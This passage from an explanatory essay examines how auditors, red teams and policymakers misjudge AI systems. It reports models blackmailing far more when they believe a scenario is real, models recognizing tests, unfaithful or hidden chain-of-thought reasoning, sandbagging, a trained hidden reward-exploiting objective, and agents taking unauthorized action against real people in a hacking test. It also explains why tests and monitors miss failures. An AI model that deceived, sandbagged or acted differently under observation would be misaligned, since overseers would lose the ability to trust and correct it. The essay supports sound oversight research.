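But such luck was uncommon. People with a completely wrong description averaged only 55 percent. And a high score on typical cases can hide the errors that matter most to an overseer. Ranking posts by writing quality agreed with ranking them by lack of toxicity on 85 percent of pairs, so a person who believed that the algorithm penalized toxic posts could do well even if it actually favored good writing. They would mispredict a vicious but beautifully written post. An ordinary user might rarely see such a post, but a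 red-teamer would write one on purpose. An update could also break the correlation without the overseer noticing.

Popowski and colleagues make a similar concession, suggesting that someone who browses for entertainment can manage with a rough idea of how a feed treats inappropriate posts, while someone who wants to discuss recovering from self-harm may need to know exactly which posts it classifies as inappropriate. They also say that predicting a system's errors often requires knowing how it works internally, which their experiment did not test.

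### From lay participants to professionals

Auditors can ask a model the same question many times, examine its logs and consult colleagues, whereas people in the social media study had about 20 minutes. A specialist can also check an answer that most of Steyvers's participants could only judge by how it sounded. The size of the errors in these studies is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals go wrong.

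Familiarity with AI may not help much by itself. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately or projected their own tastes onto it less. But the participants used such tools two days a week on average and got no feedback on their predictions during the experiment. Their experience was very different from that of professional testers, or of people in experiments that teach them a particular model's errors.

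Skill at a job does not guarantee good judgment about where AI will fail. In research by Dell'Acqua and others, access to GPT-4 could make professional management consultants do worse on a task outside its abilities, though it performed well on seemingly similar tasks. The result concerns the quality of their work, not their predictions, but it is hard to explain if they knew when to ignore the model. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, found that the benefit people got from AI help depended on both their ability and how well calibrated their beliefs were. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on untested tasks. This is a plausible argument, but the paper does not measure what practitioners expect.

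Longer use can at least change people's general opinion of a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed novices who worked either with language models or with only the internet. Between the second week and the eighth, those with language models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without came to think a model would have helped them more. The models often gave novices incorrect genetic sequences and reagents, errors that the internet-only group had no opportunity to discover.

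## What auditors miss when they infer behavior from tests

Professional auditors can often read a model's written reasoning and sometimes measure the activity inside its network, but they see only a sample of its behavior and have to infer the rest. Most of the studies below measured models rather than auditors.

### From evidence to a report

In a February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument with the help of some unpublished material. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people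 struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

METR still agreed with the conclusion. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right even though its argument didn't support it, and someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problem.

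METR also complained that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely. This omission resembles the discreteness bias, because the argument treats automation as all or nothing. But it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic thought this way, since a written argument can leave out things its writers know.

An audit involves several inferences, and a different simplification can enter at each one.

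| What the auditor has | What the auditor infers | What the inference can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one configuration | How the whole product behaves | Tools, memory, filters and other versions |
| Conduct in a test | Conduct in ordinary use | The model's response to signs of a test |
| Written reasoning | What caused the answer | Influences the model didn't write down |
| Activity in parts of the network | How the network produces its behavior | Interactions among the parts |
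| A set of findings | A conclusion for readers | Missing data, other readings and withheld evidence |

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this recognition changes what the model does, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere. An auditor who ignores evaluation awareness makes much the same mistake as the students who expected heart muscle to behave as a single fiber does in a laboratory.

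By 2025, models were fairly good at recognizing tests. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human raters 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites other work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the exact purpose of alignment tests from their transcripts.

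A model can also register the difference between evaluation and deployment without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished the two in at least some layers of all six open-weight models it examined, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. An auditor who searches transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" may therefore undercount how often models register the difference. This internal difference does not prove that a model behaves differently. Test questions often look unlike ordinary requests, and a network could register that as it registers the difference between French and English, without acting any better or worse.

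Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests how much evaluation awareness could affect test results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 percent of runs where it said it was a test. If another team wrote a less convincing scenario, and the model took it for a test nine times out of ten, the team would see blackmail in about 11 percent of runs (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1). They might report that figure as the model's tendency, although the model would still blackmail 55 percent of the time when it believed the scenario. This calculation assumes that the model's belief causes the difference, which the experiment didn't establish.

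This team would do better to make the scenario more realistic than to run the same test more often. Repetition makes rare failures easier to catch, but every repeat contains the same clues that it is a test. The team could also look at records of real use, though few outsiders can see them.

### Written reasoning and its causes

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate reasoning, before they answer. It often contains useful evidence, such as a plan to break a rule. Auditors oversimplify when they treat it as a complete record of what caused the answer.

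Researchers usually use hints to test whether a model's reasoning is "faithful", meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a different answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favors the other option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The usual score is the share of switched answers where the model acknowledged the hint.

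Anthropic ran a study of this kind in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Both models often left the hint out of their reasoning, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports faithfulness rates as low as 25 percent. In those cases, an auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint.

The result also depends on which text the auditor can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports, from a keyword count, that 87.5 percent of the models' thinking passages acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of their final answers. The gap was wider for some models. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its thinking passages and in none of its answers. Outside auditors who receive only the answers would miss most of these acknowledgments.

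Even scoring methods less crude than keyword counts disagree with each other. In *Lie to Me*, a Claude Sonnet judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7 percent, while an automated pipeline that combined text patterns with another model put it at 82.6 percent. The two differed most on sycophancy hints, by 43 percentage points. A figure such as "80 percent faithful" therefore depends partly on the scoring method. It also averages over different situations, since every model family was less faithful about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule.

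*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the test itself is flawed, because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and a model can name a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder at option B, where it finds good reasons and writes them down. Those reasons produced the answer, but the account leaves out the professor's influence. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's largest ones, but the distinction between an unfaithful account and an incomplete one is sound. If the model would have chosen A without the professor's opinion, though, an auditor still needs to know about that opinion to predict the model's next answer.

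Newer models may also leave more out of their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who learned to rely on written reasoning with last year's models could now be trusting it too much. A written plan to deceive is still a strong reason for concern, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be.

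### When the complicated account may be wrong

Some auditors try to avoid these problems by examining the network directly. A network contains neurons, small units that each output one number, called an activation. For several years, most researchers considered neurons a poor place to start. Anthropic (2023) described them as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

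The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts into cleaner features, and studied those. On this view, calling one neuron "the car neuron" was an oversimplification.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. On this reading, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that they share. The last layer of Inception v1 had looked incoherent because of flaws in the network's design, and weak tools made those flaws look worse. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training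 data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles." About 90 percent of poles had one main job, and another 7 percent had two related jobs. Cammarata had not yet understood the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

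Other evidence supports this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found in January that neurons gave as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders did. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports a prediction test. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

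*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but promotes the word "John" in both cases.

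If these findings hold up, the experts' mistake was the opposite of reductive bias. They believed the mechanism was more complicated than it is, so for years many of them studied a substitute for the network. Interpretability researchers' tools had made neurons look more muddled than they are, much as physiologists' methods had made heart muscle look more like skeletal muscle than it is. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that the more complicated of two accounts is the more careful one.

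The new account can also be oversimplified, because understanding most of a network's neurons is far from understanding the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, an auditor would still have to work out what they do together.

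According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings. That figure and Cammarata's 90 percent don't necessarily conflict, because labeling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what the network does.

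Examining a model's neurons may help auditors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to study models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who saw only the models' low test scores could easily have reported that the knowledge was gone.

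### An audit with a known answer

Auditors rarely find out whether they were right, which makes it hard to learn from experience. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) addressed this by giving a model a secret objective and asking other people to find it.

Researchers first trained a language model on material describing systematic errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

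Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out odd behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

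This is direct evidence about people auditing AI, and it suggests that access matters a great deal. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The teams also knew they were in an exercise, so they had more reason to keep looking than an auditor whose early results look fine.

The game also shows how a correct observation can lead to a poor report. An auditor could compartmentalize by noticing chocolate in a savory recipe, recording it as a harmless quirk, and doing the same with other quirks, without asking whether they had a common cause. Medical students often went wrong by looking for one cause where there were several, but the oddities in the game did have one cause. The game scored what the teams found and did not measure the beliefs that guided their search, so we can't tell from it whether the fourth team held a mistaken mental model or just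 lacked the evidence.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used a similar game to study models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the auditing team could not reliably tell which. A model that convincingly imitates a weaker one gets the same test results as a model that really is weak. More of the same tests won't distinguish them, so the auditor needs another kind of evidence.

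### Auditors inside the company

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. An auditor who tests only the final version can easily mistake the results for a description of the whole system.

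In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-member team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can still require some redactions.

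METR had already spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This evidence allowed METR to dispute a specific judgment about the company's July models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

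Better access gave METR's evaluators more evidence, but they still had to interpret it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but Lorica reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

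Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The evaluators may therefore have a good mental model of Anthropic's research, but policymakers who read the report can't check that model and have to take it partly on trust.

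OpenAI announced its own program in November, with four organizations and narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

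These projects should help with some of the weak inferences above. Apollo can examine internal use and training as well as tests, which makes evaluation awareness less of an obstacle. Transluce will see raw chains of thought, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce will also examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. OpenAI's board committee on safety will get the full report.

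Auditors also have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

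Employees can also pass on their blind spots. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, rested on the assumption that users approve of answers that serve them well. An evaluator who had spent four months in the office might have come to share that assumption, which an outsider might have questioned. This is a guess based on how groups generally work, and the embedded programs are too new to provide evidence either way.

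A narrow scope could cause a similar problem. An evaluator who knows one training run in detail may feel they understand the company's models, and say more about the other runs than the evidence supports. Transluce plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, which should help readers see the limits of its knowledge. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test by rerunning it, which they can't do with four months of work inside a company.

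## What red teams miss when they choose where to look

Like auditors, red-teamers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so what they find depends heavily on where they look. Researchers have studied how red teams work and how instructions affect their results, but this work doesn't measure what red-teamers believe about the systems they test. The link between a reductive mental model and a missed failure is therefore mostly inferred, though simple arithmetic supports some of it.

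### From a belief to a verdict

A red team uses its mental model of a system to form hypotheses about what might make it fail. The team designs tests around those hypotheses and continues until it meets a stopping rule, such as a deadline or a number of attempts. If no test has produced a failure by then, someone may conclude that the system is safe to release.

Suppose a bank hires a red team to test its customer assistant, and the team believes that the assistant's behavior depends on the subject of the request. The team lists 20 risky subjects, writes 50 requests about each, and stops when the assistant has answered all 1,000 acceptably. Every request is a single short message, so the team can't discover a failure that appears only in long conversations. The clean results may still make the team more confident in its mental model.

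### Causes that matter only in combination

Varying one feature at a time is a sensible way to find causes that act separately, but it can completely miss causes that act together. Suppose features A and B each appear independently in 5 percent of prompts, and the system fails on 40 percent of prompts that have both features and on no others. Both appear in 0.25 percent of prompts (0.05 × 0.05), so the overall failure rate is 0.1 percent (0.0025 × 0.4). A team could divide 1,000 tests in several ways.

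| Features in the prompt | Failure rate | Random prompts | One feature at a time | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | About 902 | 334 | 250 |
| A only | 0% | About 48 | 333 | 250 |
| B only | 0% | About 48 | 333 | 250 |
| Both | 40% | 2 or 3 | 0 | 250 |
| **Chance of finding a failure** | | 63% | 0% | Almost 100% |

A thousand random tests include only two or three prompts with both features needed to trigger the failure, so 37 percent of the time they produce no failures. A team that tests each feature separately on a plain prompt will never find the problem, however many tests it runs. If the team divides the thousand tests equally among the four combinations of the two features, it should see about 100 failures.

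The team that varied one feature at a time could correctly report that neither A nor B causes failures by itself. It would be mistaken, though, to assume the features don't interact. Medical students made a similar mistake when they treated connected parts of the circulation as separate.

Equal shares have drawbacks too. They produce failures in about 10 percent of tests, so anyone who took that for the failure rate in ordinary use would overestimate it by a factor of 100. The team also has to suspect both features in advance. Twenty candidate features make 190 pairs, so testing each pair ten times would take 1,900 tests. If a pair causes failures 40 percent of the time, ten tests would catch at least one failure with more than 99 percent probability. But there are also 1,140 groups of three and over a million combinations in all, so the team still needs a mental model to decide which ones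 to try. Random prompts don't depend on a good guess, which is a reason to use them for some of the tests.

### What a clean run of tests proves

If n random tests all pass, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n, so a system with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

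After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 percent, which allows up to 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The system with the two interacting features would fail about 10,000 times. A team would need 30 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses.

The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses that follow, and a reductive mental model can make this seem true when it isn't. Someone who overlooks how similar the tests are may count 1,000 rewordings of 20 ideas as 1,000 independent tests. If all rewordings of an idea get the same result, the team has effectively run only 20 tests, and the bound is about 15 percent. Someone who thinks of the system as fixed may apply last month's bound to a version with new tools. A bound on the average rate also offers little protection against an attacker, who could put both features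 in every prompt and succeed 40 percent of the time.

Evaluation awareness also breaks the assumption, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it. Unnoticed failures break it too. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this came to light after its security team noticed unusual data transfers.

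As Roig points out, a score of 75 percent doesn't show whether the remaining cases fail at random or in a pattern. An overseer needs to know this in addition to an accurate failure rate.

### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Few teams can run 30 million tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) looks for warning signs in much smaller sets of prompts. A prompt that draws a refusal every time a tester tries it may still have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt, or calculate it for a particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

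They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the top 1 percent of 1,000 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1 percent have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). For prompts ten times rarer, the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If this pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, which would have about a 1.7 percent chance of drawing the harmful answer. The actual method plots −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts and fits a straight line to the ten highest values.

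Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

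The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or roughly a factor of 50. If nearly three-quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest were probably wrong by a factor of thousands on average.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but doesn't count other wordings of that answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

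The method can also help red-teamers choose where to focus. The researchers considered a team choosing between many prompts from a cheap AI model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better choice 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

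The main limit is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source and did not study what happens when users change or attackers adapt. Their larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, while a popular system may receive billions of queries a day. The method also needs at least some test prompts with a nonzero chance of eliciting the unwanted behavior. In the two-feature example, there is a 78 percent chance that none of 100 random prompts would have both features. Every elicitation probability would then be zero, leaving no trend to extend.

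### Scope, staffing and time

Red teams vary widely in what they look for and how long they look. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 cases of red teaming by people and 190 automated methods. Some instructions asked testers to find any harmful behavior, while others named a single area such as medicine. The testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some automated searches stopped after a fixed number of queries, and others stopped when the results stabilized. Some published reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions, so readers can't tell what the team was trying to find.

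The researchers then tested whether instructions affect how often attacks succeed. They took the instructions from five real exercises and adapted them to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad kind of harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples of harm, and lower when they defined it explicitly.

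Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red team's coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery." Their experiment supports this for AI attackers, but language models are very sensitive to wording, and human red-teamers may respond differently. A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean broader coverage, because an attacker can succeed repeatedly with variations on one idea. A manager who chose instructions by their success rate might therefore end up with a narrower search.

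Outsiders can rarely watch red teams at work because companies keep much of it confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relied on interviews partly for this reason. It asked 22 practitioners how they created or reused test datasets, sorted harms into categories and evaluated results. Reusing a dataset saves work, but the team also takes on its creators' ideas about what can go wrong. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked red-teamers about their strategies and how they worked with the rest of their organizations. Both studies included students or young university researchers, so they don't describe company teams alone. Interviews can record how practitioners explain their choices, but they are much less useful for learning which failures those choices caused them to miss.

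According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), red-teamers also have no consensus on the scope or structure of their work or on how to assess it, which raises the concern that some exercises are more for show than for reducing risk. Without an agreed rule for when to stop, a team that searches for two weeks and one that searches for 30 minutes can both report finding no serious problems.

### How quickly a verdict expires

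Even a careful verdict applies only to the models the team tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had deliberately left a way into that network. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in.

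AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra compromised the new network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer."

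The conditions favored the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling," and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A short run of failures can't exclude this, since a model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate of about 22 percent.

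Tests by Irregular, a security company, show a similar change. Its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found "clear limitations against hardened targets." Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with its successor on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

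The verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol may still be accurate for that model, but it becomes reductive when someone uses it to predict what the next model can do or to decide how well a company needs to defend itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations." The agency considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* by fromIT, a company that sells security services.

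### What red teams promise

Red-teamers can fairly reply that they set out to find examples of failure and never promised coverage. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which defines red teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." One example proves that a flaw exists, and a good guess can find one far faster than random testing. In the two-feature example, a red-teamer who guessed the right combination would have a 92 percent chance of seeing a failure within five attempts. Random testing would need about 2,550 attempts for the same chance.

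This is a good answer to the complaint that red teams don't sample at random, but it also limits how others can use the results. A company that cites a clean red-team exercise as a reason to release a model is relying on coverage that, by this account, the team never promised.

If red teamers who usually find a serious failure within a day spend two weeks on a new model without finding one, the model has probably improved in the places they know to look. But models' abilities are so uneven that its worst failures may be somewhere else.

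Readers can better judge what an absence of reported failures means if the team discloses how it searched. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions as part of the method. Some teams withhold them to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable concern, but they could still report which broad features they varied, whether they tried them in combination, and why they stopped.

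## What policymakers miss when they write rules for AI

An auditor or red-teamer can drop a mistaken belief about AI after the next test, but policymakers who have written that belief into a rule must amend the rule. Until they do, people who never shared the belief have to act on it. No study described here measured what policymakers believe about AI, so any claim about their mental models is an inference from the wording of laws and proposals and from how well these have applied to later events.

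### Training compute as a first filter

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵. The model's developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

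Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. This gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Both models are well below the EU's threshold, but a threshold set between them would have covered the weaker model and not the stronger one. Training compute also doesn't account for tools or the time newer models spend reasoning before they answer.

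In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, it costs little to calculate, and it tends to rise with capability. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

The AI Act mostly follows this advice. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or move the threshold. Mistakes are easier to correct when the threshold wrongly includes a model, because the developer has every reason to complain. The Commission has to find wrongly excluded models itself, since their developers have no reason to report them.

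### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by a different number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining.

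GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that loss equals a perplexity of about 2.5, which is like choosing between two or three equally likely tokens each time. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

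Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross any of them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

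Anthropic's chief science officer replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, in part because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's composite score for capability. Its figures come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) and from 凤凰网's Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

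| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

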